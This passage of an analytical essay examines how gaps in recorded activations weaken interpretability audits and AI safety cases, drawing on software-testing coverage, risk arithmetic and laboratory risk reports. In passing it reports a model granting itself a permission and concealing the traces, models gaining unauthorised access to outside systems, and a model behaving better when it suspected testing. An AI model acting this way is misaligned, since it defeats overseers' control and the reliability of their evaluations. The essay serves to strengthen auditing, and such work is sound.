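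*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports higher scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Those models are much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the scores do not show that researchers can now explain more of a frontier model.

Scores from different papers may not measure the same thing. Researchers usually cut a graph down before reading it, and whatever they remove counts as unexplained. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while a version with 27 nodes had 0.58. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter definition from the website Neuronpedia, which counts only features that someone has put into a labelled group, so a feature without a group lowers the score just as an error node would.

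Both scores also leave out attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues hold these patterns fixed when they build a graph, so the graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option but did not show how the model identified that option, and the completeness score could be high despite this gap.

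Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. In another example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Auditors most need explanations for unusual prompts like this one, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them. An average score over ordinary prompts is therefore a poor measure of how well the transcoder explains the model's response to an attack.

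A third kind of score, faithfulness, measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when the researcher replaces everything outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by automated methods. On four language-model tasks, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the model's answers on new prompts less well than the other circuit did in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

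The choice of replacement values can greatly increase how often a faithfulness score favours the worse circuit. Geng and colleagues tested their own variants of a circuit that compares years. The score favoured the worse variant in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced signals from outside the circuit with values from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they used zeros. Researchers therefore need to report the replacement values along with the score.

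### Coverage in software testing

Software engineers have measured coverage for decades, and regulators require it for some aircraft software. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) defines coverage as the extent to which a verification activity has met its objectives. It describes several kinds. The weakest, statement coverage, requires the tests to run every line at least once.

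One of their examples shows why complete coverage is not enough. A program divides $z$ by $x$ if $x$ is above 1 and $y$ is 0. A test with $x = 2$ and $y = 0$ runs the division. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the same test would still run the division and give the same result, so coverage would be complete but the test would miss the bug. Similarly, recording an activation shows that the computation reached that point, but the value may still be wrong or mean something other than what the researcher thinks.

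For the most critical aircraft software, the standard DO-178B requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means engineers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "A or B", three tests are enough: only A true, only B true, and neither true. With this method, a decision with 36 conditions needs as few as 37 tests. Testing every combination would take 69 billion tests, or 22 years at 100 tests per second.

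The drawback is much the same as for single-site patching. "Or" and "exclusive or" give the same results on the three combinations the engineer tested. They differ only on the one the engineer skipped, where both conditions are true and "exclusive or" is false.

Hayhurst and colleagues also warn that coverage of source code can differ from coverage of the compiled program. They cite an estimate that tests which run every statement of complex source code might run 75% or less of the compiled instructions. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), which concerns the successor to DO-178B, lists tracing source code to compiled code as one of two tasks that had been hard because few tools supported them. Interpretability has a similar gap between a model's Python modules and the fused kernels that replace them.

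Software engineers disagree about how well coverage measures the quality of a set of tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and checked how many artificial bugs each set caught. When they compared sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and bugs caught was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage were no better as predictors. They recommend using coverage to find undertested parts of a program, but not as a target.

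Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) dispute the method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, which Holmes also co-wrote. They argue that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed, because developers raise coverage by adding tests. In their data on 231 real bugs, sets of tests with higher coverage were more likely to find the bug, and they were also larger.

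The papers disagree about how well coverage predicts bugs caught, but neither treats full coverage as proof that a program is correct. The earlier paper's advice suits interpretability, where there is even less evidence that higher coverage means a better audit. A list of the sites a tool missed is useful to an auditor whether or not the percentage predicts the quality of the audit.

Aircraft engineers first write tests from the requirements, then measure which code those tests failed to run, and then ask why. The cause may be a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against writing tests from the code itself, because such tests cannot reveal that the code does the wrong thing. An interpretability audit could work in the same order, starting with the question it is meant to answer and then checking which relevant parts of the model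 the tool missed.

### A tool that lists what it missed

Interpretability tools could record what they fail to inspect, following the example of fvcore, an open-source library from Facebook that estimates how much arithmetic a model does. The library runs the model once on an example input, lists the operations, and applies a counting rule to each type. It also keeps two lists of what it could not count properly, according to Facebook's *Source code for fvcore.nn.jit_analysis*.

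- `unsupported_ops()` lists the operations for which the library has no rule, with the number of times each occurred.
- `uncalled_modules()` lists the modules that the program never called during the run.

By default, the fvcore library warns about operators it doesn't support and lists modules that were never called. An uncalled module may be unused, or the program may have called its `forward` method directly, which also bypasses PyTorch hooks without warning. Someone planning to hook every module could run fvcore first and check the list of uncalled modules.

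The list of uncalled modules would also help auditors find code that runs only on some inputs. In the earlier example of a graph break, the model used its `rescale` module only when a norm exceeded 10. On an ordinary prompt, fvcore would report `rescale` as uncalled, and an auditor would know to look for a prompt that triggers it. If the branch contained only plain functions, the list would not include it.

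The library deliberately ignores 58 types of operation that it treats as involving no arithmetic, including ReLU, masking values and selecting a maximum, and leaves them off its list of unsupported operations. This makes sense for estimating how much computation a model needs, but these operations determine which neurons are active and which tokens a head can attend to. An interpretability tool that borrowed the design should print its list of ignored operations as well.

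An equivalent report for activations would compare the sites in the model's configuration with those the user requested and those the tool recorded. Zhang and colleagues' execution records already cover part of this comparison for each request, but only for the readings the operator declared.

### Proposals for reporting

In 2026, several researchers proposed ways to make interpretability studies easier to check. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

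Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time. The community would turn the practices that work into guidelines, and auditors would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it. They cite a precedent from biology, the MIAME standard, which lists the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it.

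The paper's example guidelines for common pitfalls include testing explanations on new data, reporting negative cases, comparing results with random baselines and confirming them with interventions. Its guidelines for particular methods use the word "coverage" once, for whether a feature responds to every instance of the concept it supposedly represents. This check is useful, but researchers could follow all of these guidelines without reporting which layers, tokens or requests their tool recorded.

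Under Kadu and colleagues' checklist for patching studies, researchers should record the internal states that their experiments reached as well as the model's answers, because those states determine which explanations the experiment can rule out. Researchers who claim that an effect carries over should also declare which states they tested and how small a change they would accept. This amounts to a coverage report for interventions, although it omits values that the software failed to capture.

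### A sample coverage statement

The statement below combines ideas from software testing, fvcore and the patching checklist with the checks in the previous section. It is not an existing standard. In the invented audit it describes, the auditors want to know whether a 32-layer chat model reacts to instructions hidden in a document. Each layer of the model has the ten named values listed above.

| Item | Example entry |
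|---|---|
| Model | exact release name and checksum of the weights; bfloat16, not quantised; same weights file as the public service |
| Software | versions of PyTorch, the inference engine, the attention kernel and the recording tool |
| Execution mode | eager execution with fused attention; the public service uses CUDA graphs |
| Sites requested | 43 of 320: the residual stream after all 32 layers, and attention patterns in 11 layers |
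| Sites recorded | 32 of 43: every residual stream, no attention patterns |
| Tokens | the last prompt token and all generated tokens that the model processed; 100 of 599 for a 500-token prompt with a 100-token answer |
| Inputs | 2,000 English prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, half with a hidden instruction; 1,940 complete records, 60 incomplete because a buffer was full |
| Unsupported operations | the inside of the fused attention kernel, once per layer in every pass |
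| Parity result | largest difference in output scores from the original model: 0.006 on 50 prompts; limit set in advance: 0.01 |
| Interventions | residual stream patched at 8 layers, one at a time; no joint patching |
| Explained values | sparse autoencoder at layer 16 only, with an error of 0.16 on these prompts |
| Kept for recomputation | all token numbers and the weights, for 12 months |
| Exclusions | images, tool use, other languages, longer prompts |

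The most important line is probably the one reporting that no attention patterns were recorded. Methods such as Attention Tracker need these patterns to detect hidden instructions, so the auditors can't use such methods on the existing recordings. They kept the tokens and the weights, though, so they could rerun the prompts with an attention implementation that stores the patterns. Without the line about requested sites, a reader would see 32 complete recordings and might not realise that anything had failed.

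The 60 incomplete records are only 3% of the total, but if the buffer filled up mostly on long prompts, the audit has less evidence about long prompts than the overall percentage suggests. The auditors should say which prompts were affected.

The statement also limits what they can claim. They could say that a probe on the residual stream, at the last prompt token and during the answer, found no reaction to hidden instructions in 1,940 English prompts of up to 1,000 tokens. Saying that the model does not react to hidden instructions would go far beyond this evidence.

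Such a form may invite box-ticking. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. A coverage percentage is also easy to inflate. In the example at the start of this section, the colleague who recorded the residual stream at every token could also record the normalised inputs, queries, keys and values. This would raise the share of sites recorded from 10% to 50%, although anyone could already have computed all of these from the stream. The colleague would then meet a reviewer's 50% coverage requirement without providing any new information.

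This is a good reason not to set a minimum percentage. The sample statement has no pass mark or total score, and most of its entries are lists or counts that another researcher with access to the model could check. Software could fill in many of them, much as fvcore prints its warnings, which would make it harder for researchers to leave out an embarrassing one. Lan and colleagues likewise argue that guidelines should be one consideration among many in judging a study.

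A careless or self-serving auditor could still choose easy sites and describe them accurately. The form can't prevent that, but it lets a reader check whether the sites suit the question. In this case, a reader who knows that hidden instructions often show up in attention would see the zero for attention and ask for a second run.

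## What unseen computation does to a safety case

Auditors usually inspect a model to help someone decide whether to release it or keep it in service. The people making that decision need to know how much a gap in the recordings weakens the case for going ahead. That depends on what the auditors claim, because the same gap can leave one conclusion unsupported without affecting another.

### Claim, argument and evidence

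Safety cases come from older industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces them to 1965, when Britain formally introduced them for nuclear power. For AI, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer typically prepares the case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide.

A safety case has three parts, shown here for the invented audit of hidden instructions in the previous section.

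| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not react to instructions hidden in documents. |
| Evidence | A probe on the residual stream found no reaction in 1,940 test prompts. |
| Argument | A reaction would appear in the vectors that the auditors recorded, the probe would recognise it there, and users' documents resemble the test documents. |

If any step in a safety case's argument fails, its claim can be false even when the evidence is accurate. Blind spots affect the step about where a reaction would appear.

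Safety cases can easily omit the argument that links evidence to claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. If auditors based a safety claim directly on activations in this way, their safety case would have no place to discuss which activations they had recorded.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) accepts that safety cases rely on simplifications, but argues that developers should show that each one is "true enough" for the decision. "We recorded the residual stream" might be true enough for debugging a probe, but not for a decision about long documents if the tool dropped its readings mainly on long prompts.

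Inspecting internals matters most for capable models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for a system's safety into four categories, one of which is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. A developer who can show this has little need to look inside the model. Once the model is capable of serious harm, the developer has to argue that it won't cause any, and its behaviour in tests may not be enough to show this.

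### Presence and absence

One good reading of a model's internals can show that a mechanism is present. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had. The model then removed the traces and described the removal as harmless tidying. Researchers found that its internal representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time.

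Such a finding can rest on very incomplete recordings. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the model's system card, Anthropic trained its sparse autoencoder on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Other layers might have explained more about the cover-up, but nothing in them could change the fact that these features were active.

A claim that something is absent is much more fragile. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Staff found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which they believed the model could have reached the internet. To save time, they relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. When they scanned that set in August, they found a fourth incident, from January.

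The gap did not affect the first three findings. But anyone who had concluded in July that there were only three incidents would have been wrong, no matter how carefully staff had read the 141,000 transcripts. The transcripts recorded text rather than activations, but the same reasoning applies to a model's internals.

### The arithmetic of a clean audit

A small calculation shows how much a clean result should reassure a decision-maker. It needs three numbers:

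- $p$ is the chance, before the audit, that the model contains a harmful mechanism.
- $q$ is the chance that such a mechanism, if it exists, leaves a trace where the tool reads.
- $d$ is the chance that the auditors detect a trace that is there.

Assume for now that the audit never raises a false alarm. A harmful mechanism then escapes with probability $1 - qd$, and a harmless model always passes. The chance that a model which passed is harmful is therefore:

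$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{clean audit}) = \frac{p(1-qd)}{1-pqd}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.10 and $d$ is 0.8. The table follows 1,000 models through an audit with good coverage and one with poor coverage.

| | $q = 0.9$ | $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a harmful mechanism | 100 | 100 |
| Mechanisms that leave a trace where the tool reads | 90 | 50 |
| Mechanisms that the auditors detect | 72 | 40 |
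| Mechanisms that they miss | 28 | 60 |
| Models that pass, including 900 harmless ones | 928 | 960 |
| Chance that a model which passed is harmful | 3.0% | 6.3% |

These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If $p$ were 0.20, the audit with good coverage would leave a risk of 6.5%.

A better detector cannot make up for poor coverage. With $q$ at 0.5, even a perfect detector ($d = 1$) would leave a risk of 5.3%, because half the mechanisms give it nothing to detect. The ordinary detector would leave a lower risk than that if $q$ rose to 0.9.

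If the hooks never ran, all 1,000 models pass, including the 100 harmful ones, so the risk is still 10%. Auditors who believe that $q$ was 0.9 will report 3.0%. Nothing in their results will look odd, because they saw no alarms, as they had hoped.

Anthropic had a failure of this kind, although it involved a safeguard rather than a research tool. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that the company uses to block requests for help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A count of blocked requests in those chats would have been zero whatever the contractors asked. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document that disclosed the gap, adds that nobody had noticed it earlier and that the company retroactively changed one of its risk ratings.

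Auditors can account for doubts about the hooks by replacing $qd$ in the formula with $rqd$, where $r$ is the chance that the recording worked. With good coverage, an auditor who is 90% sure of the hooks should report a risk of 3.8%, and one who is only 50% sure should report 6.6%. Passing a hook test that takes a few lines of code can therefore lower the reported risk as much as a large improvement in the probe.

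False alarms matter more for claims that something is present. Suppose the audit wrongly flags 1% of the 900 harmless models, adding nine false alarms. Then 72 of 81 alarms (89%) are real with good coverage, compared with 40 of 49 (82%) with poor coverage. Poor coverage doubles the risk that remains after a clean audit but makes an alarm only slightly less trustworthy. Researchers can also check an alarm, for example by changing the suspicious value and seeing whether the behaviour changes, whereas a clean result gives them nothing to follow up.

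### Why $q$ is not a coverage percentage

The share of recorded operations can be a very poor estimate of $q$ in the formula, because $q$ depends on where and when the harmful mechanism acts.

Suppose a tool records one token in 20, chosen at random. A mechanism that acts at a single token has a 5% chance of being recorded. One that acts at 60 tokens has a $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or 95%, chance of being recorded at least once. With $p$ and $d$ as before, the risk remaining after a clean audit is 9.6% for the brief mechanism and 2.6% for the persistent one, although the tool recorded 5% of the tokens in both cases.

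Full coverage does not guarantee a high $q$ either. If the mechanism responds only to a phrase that appears in none of the test prompts, $q$ is zero even if the tool records every operation on every prompt.

A better way to estimate these numbers is to plant mechanisms on purpose and count how many an audit finds. This measures $q$ and $d$ together. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes an exercise with three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models.

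Three out of three is a good result but a small sample. If the true detection rate were only 37%, the same team would still find all three about one time in 20. At that rate, a clean audit would reduce a 10% risk only to 6.5%. The exercise also tested a whole audit, not just the reading of activations, and planted sabotage may be easier to find than a problem that arises by accident. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not fully repeated these exercises with its newest tools or on its most capable models.

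### What the residual stream can reveal

An engineer might object that most unrecorded sites in a transformer do not matter. Every attention block and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, and the scores for the next token depend only on that stream. An unrecorded attention pattern can therefore change the answer only through the stream, where a tool can read the effect.

If auditors save the residual stream after every layer, at every token, in the run that produced the answer, they have captured the effects of every block that contributed. With the weights, they can also recompute what happened inside each block. Recovering a missing attention pattern then takes time, but no evidence is lost, so $q$ can be high even though the tool recorded only one site in ten.

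Few audits record that much, and the objection gets weaker with each thing they leave out. Tokens are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a document contains a hidden instruction at token 200, and the model recognises it there in layer 5. The result stays in the residual stream at token 200 until an attention head at a later token retrieves it. If no head has done so by the last prompt token, a tool that reads only that token will miss the result, and the model might not use it until halfway through its answer.

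Unread layers cause a similar problem. In a 60-layer model, a tool that reads only the residual stream after layer 40 misses everything the last 20 layers write at that token. Those layers can affect the earlier ones only through the token the model outputs, which it then processes as input. This reduces a vector with thousands of entries to a single token, and many different computations can produce the same token.

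Reading only the end of the stream does not help much, because later blocks can erase what earlier ones wrote. In this example, the stream has two entries.

| Step | Vector added | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | (1, 0) |
| An attention head marks the text as an instruction | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| An MLP reads the mark and changes the answer | (3, 0) | (4, 2) |
| Another head removes the mark | (0, −2) | (4, 0) |

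The final vector contains the changed answer but not the mark that caused it. A different model could reach (4, 0) by adding (3, 0) for a harmless reason, and its final vector would be the same.

Even a recorded effect is useful only if someone recognises it. Sparse autoencoders leave part of each vector unexplained. A less obvious problem is absorption, which Lan and colleagues warn can make a feature fail to respond to some examples of the concept it seems to represent. Newer tools may help people recognise effects. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to turn activations into readable text, but the method still needs a recorded activation.

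The auditors may also have recorded a research copy whose weights differ from those of the served model. Even a complete record would then describe the wrong model's computation.

When auditors record the whole stream, mechanisms often go unrecognised instead of unrecorded. If every mechanism leaves a trace but the auditors recognise only 40% of traces, $q$ is 1 and $d$ is 0.4. A clean audit then leaves a risk of 6.3%, the same as when $q$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.8. But auditors with a full record can search it again when they have a better detector.

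### Can interpretability support assurance?

One of the most specific proposals for using interpretability in a safety case came from Anthropic in 2024, when Roger Grosse published three sketches of arguments that a company might make about a highly capable model. One was based on interpretability, one on control measures and one on the model's incentives. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* quotes the post's acknowledgment that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

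In the interpretability sketch, the developer uses sparse autoencoders or similar methods to find highly concerning features, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and monitors them in deployment. If these features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks how anyone would find these features. They must be almost inactive on harmless text, or the developer would have to withdraw the model at once. But the usual automated method for labelling a feature needs text that activates it.

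If a model passes a safety test when its activation count is low, blind spots can help it pass, because activations the tool misses also lower the count. A hook that never runs gives a count of zero, so the model passes. If the tool records one response in ten at random, five recorded activations suggest about fifty in total. The test is safe only if the developer also counts how many responses the tool read.

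UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has considered two roles for interpretability in a safety case. Interpretability could detect misalignment, with a red team or other evidence to show how accurate the detection is, or it could help remove misalignment. In the first role, $q$ and $d$ can be measured if the red team plants problems for the detection team to find.

Supporters of interpretability argue that behaviour alone is poor evidence. According to *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025), red teaming and training on human preferences struggle to produce evidence that outsiders can verify, whereas interpretability can show what causes a model's behaviour. The paper recommends that auditors, certifiers and insurers use such evidence, lists audit coverage as one thing to measure, and proposes pilot audits on medium-sized open models. Its strongest point is that two models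 can give the same answers for different reasons, and examining their internals may be the only way to tell which reasons will lead to trouble later.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious. It expects techniques for studying a model's internals to help discover its properties and, "if thorough enough", help build safety cases. The condition applies only to safety cases, which makes sense because a partial view of a model can show that a property is present but not that it is absent.

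Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception in superintelligent systems. He was responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and to a view that Nanda had once shared. On that view, looking inside a model is the way to highly reliable safeguards, because a model can fake its answers much more easily than its thoughts.

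Nanda gave several reasons for doubt. Current tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy rules as well as clean mechanisms. Proving that a model contains no deceptive mechanism is especially hard, because nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of it would be enough. Nanda was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thought that a failure to show it "tells us little".

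Nanda still recommended using interpretability, together with behavioural tests, which he thought had equally deep problems. For example, probes that take little compute could screen every request, and more intensive checks could run when a probe raises an alarm. Nanda was also unsure about the forecast, partly because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not.

The calculation above supports Nanda's main point. If half of all harmful mechanisms leave no trace where the tool reads, no detector can bring a 10% risk below 5.3%, which is far from high reliability. But how informative a clean result is depends on the audit. A drop from 10% to 3% is useful if there is good evidence for $q$ and $d$.

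Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can measure $q$ and $d$ for a mechanism that nobody has seen. Planted mechanisms give an estimate only for problems that resemble them. Supporters can reply that every safety test has this weakness, and Nanda would probably agree, since he expects no method to be highly reliable.

### What laboratories report

Real safety cases for AI are less tidy than the sketches. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and was 60 pages long. Working on a real deployment exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

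Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 relies partly on several person-weeks of open-ended work by interpretability researchers. Anthropic thinks this work would likely, though not certainly, have caught coherent misaligned goals active in a wide variety of contexts. It does not think the work would have caught misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers did not study.

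That statement is unusually clear about what a clean result covers, and it matches the example of the 60 tokens and the single token. But the passage on interpretability, which refers readers to the system card for the main findings, gives only the time spent and doesn't list layers, tokens or numbers of prompts. Several person-weeks of work with a faulty hook would therefore sound just as thorough.

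Anthropic is more specific in the same report about the AI monitors that read the text of its staff's coding sessions. These monitors cover at least 10% of most users' prompts, but they don't cover every internal use of the model or any use by outside customers. Anthropic also says it tested parts of this monitoring but never the whole system end to end. A similar paragraph about activations would provide most of the information needed for a coverage statement.

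METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model. One of the sabotage report's four general claims is that the alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals. That claim draws on interpretability, simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. A blind spot in interpretability would weaken the case, but the other three sources would still support it.

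However, the other evidence partly depends on interpretability. Opus 4.6 sometimes behaved better when it suspected a test, which casts doubt on behavioural results. According to a passage of the report quoted by Upstox, the news service of an Indian broker, Anthropic does not think this hid important problems. Its reasons include better tests, behaviour in pilot deployments and interpretability tools. If those tools had missed something, the company would also have less reason to trust the simulated scenarios.

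The next full assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), makes its argument in eight numbered claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how they fit together. Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many contexts, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some. For each kind, it multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists by the expected harm and by the share of harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

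Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight undetected. Many later claims rest on inferring that a problem does not exist from a lack of evidence for it, which is reasonable only if Claim 1 is true. In the formula above, Claim 1 supports a high $qd$, which the later claims use to get low risk estimates from clean results.

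Even if Claim 1 is true, a recording tool can fail by accident. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. He points out that Claude had unintended internet access in about 141,000 evaluation runs, and that nobody noticed until events at OpenAI prompted a review. This is a fair objection to any argument that "we would have seen it", but it does not show that Anthropic's readings of activations were faulty.

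Mowshowitz also quotes the report's definition of misalignment as a property of a particular computation, which "need not be observable". By this definition, a model can be misaligned even when its output looks harmless. Behavioural tests alone cannot settle whether a model is misaligned, so a safety case needs evidence from the model's internals more than METR's list of sources suggests.

Anthropic does give some details of coverage elsewhere. The digest of the Mythos Preview system card identifies the autoencoder's layer and describes the model as a snapshot from the later stages of training. From this, a reader can tell that the autoencoder did not cover the last third of the layers, and can ask how much the model changed between the snapshot and the release.

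### Repairing the argument

Auditors who find a gap can limit their claim to the tokens and prompts they recorded. Anthropic's statement about contexts its researchers did not study is an example. A narrower claim is easier to defend, but a regulator still has to decide about the whole model, so other evidence has to cover what the auditors did not record.

Barrett and colleagues usefully suggest that the decision-maker also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. The list would include "We have no attention patterns," with either a reason the decision can stand without them or a request for a second run.

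Independent evidence can fill part of the gap. Anthropic researchers propose "many largely-independent lines of defense" in an essay on the company's Alignment Science blog, including interpretability audits, behavioural red teaming and monitoring soon after release. A second check adds less if it shares the first one's blind spots. The table starts from the audit with poor coverage, where $q$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.8, and assumes that both checks find no problems.

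| Second check | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3% |
| A new probe, equally good, on the same recordings | 5.5% |
| An equally good audit whose misses are unrelated to the first one's | 3.8% |
| Any probe that relies on the same hooks, if they never ran | 10% |

A new probe helps only with mechanisms that left a trace in the recordings, while an unrelated check might also catch mechanisms that left none. In practice, though, two checks rarely fail independently, particularly if auditors use one to decide whether to trust the other, as Anthropic did with interpretability and behavioural tests.

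A safety case can also leave a margin for the unseen parts. Suppose a regulator accepts a risk of at most 5%, and the risk before the audit is 10%. The audit then needs a $qd$ of at least 0.53, so if $d$ is 0.8, $q$ must be at least 0.66. If the auditors can say only that $q$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the case fails at the lower end, and they should not rely on the middle of the range, where it would pass.

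Anthropic left a margin of this kind in August, in words rather than numbers. Its claims implied that the risk from misalignment was very low, but it rated the risk "low" because it had become less certain. This is sensible, but readers cannot tell how large the margin is or which uncertainties it covers. It probably does not cover a gap in the recordings that nobody has discovered.

A safety case also needs rechecking when the software changes. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. They cite an older criticism of cases that become "shelf-ware", and they fault work on AI safety cases for focusing on the moment of deployment.

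A safety case that relies on evidence from a model's internals can go out of date even if the model stays the same. A new attention kernel, inference engine or version of a Python library can move a hook or stop it from running. The case should therefore list software versions among its assumptions, and someone should repeat the hook and canary tests whenever any of those versions changes.

New models raise the same issue. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains low, as set out in the August report. That report covered the period up to 15 July, before Anthropic released the previous Opus model. The judgement may well be right, but readers need to know which measurements the company repeated on Opus 5.5 and which it carried over from earlier models.

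Customers are in a harder position. Barrett and colleagues considered a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its machines. The company could build a safety case for the underlying model into its own, but frontier developers do not currently provide one. Without it, the company cannot tell which changes to its own setup would undermine the developer's evidence.

The most direct protection is to refuse to run when readings are missing. Blum and colleagues built a simple version into Origami, whose compiler rejects a request for a site that the model does not expose, so the program stops before it can return an empty record. Zhang and colleagues' filter goes further and withholds an answer if a required reading is missing.

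Refusal inconveniences a user every time a reading is dropped, so an operator with a busy server may be tempted to turn the rule off. The rule also protects only the readings that someone thought to require. Applying the same rule in an audit before release is less disruptive, because no user is waiting. If the expected readings are missing, the audit has no result. In the example with the dead hooks, the auditors would have nothing to report, and their estimate of the risk would correctly stay at 10%.
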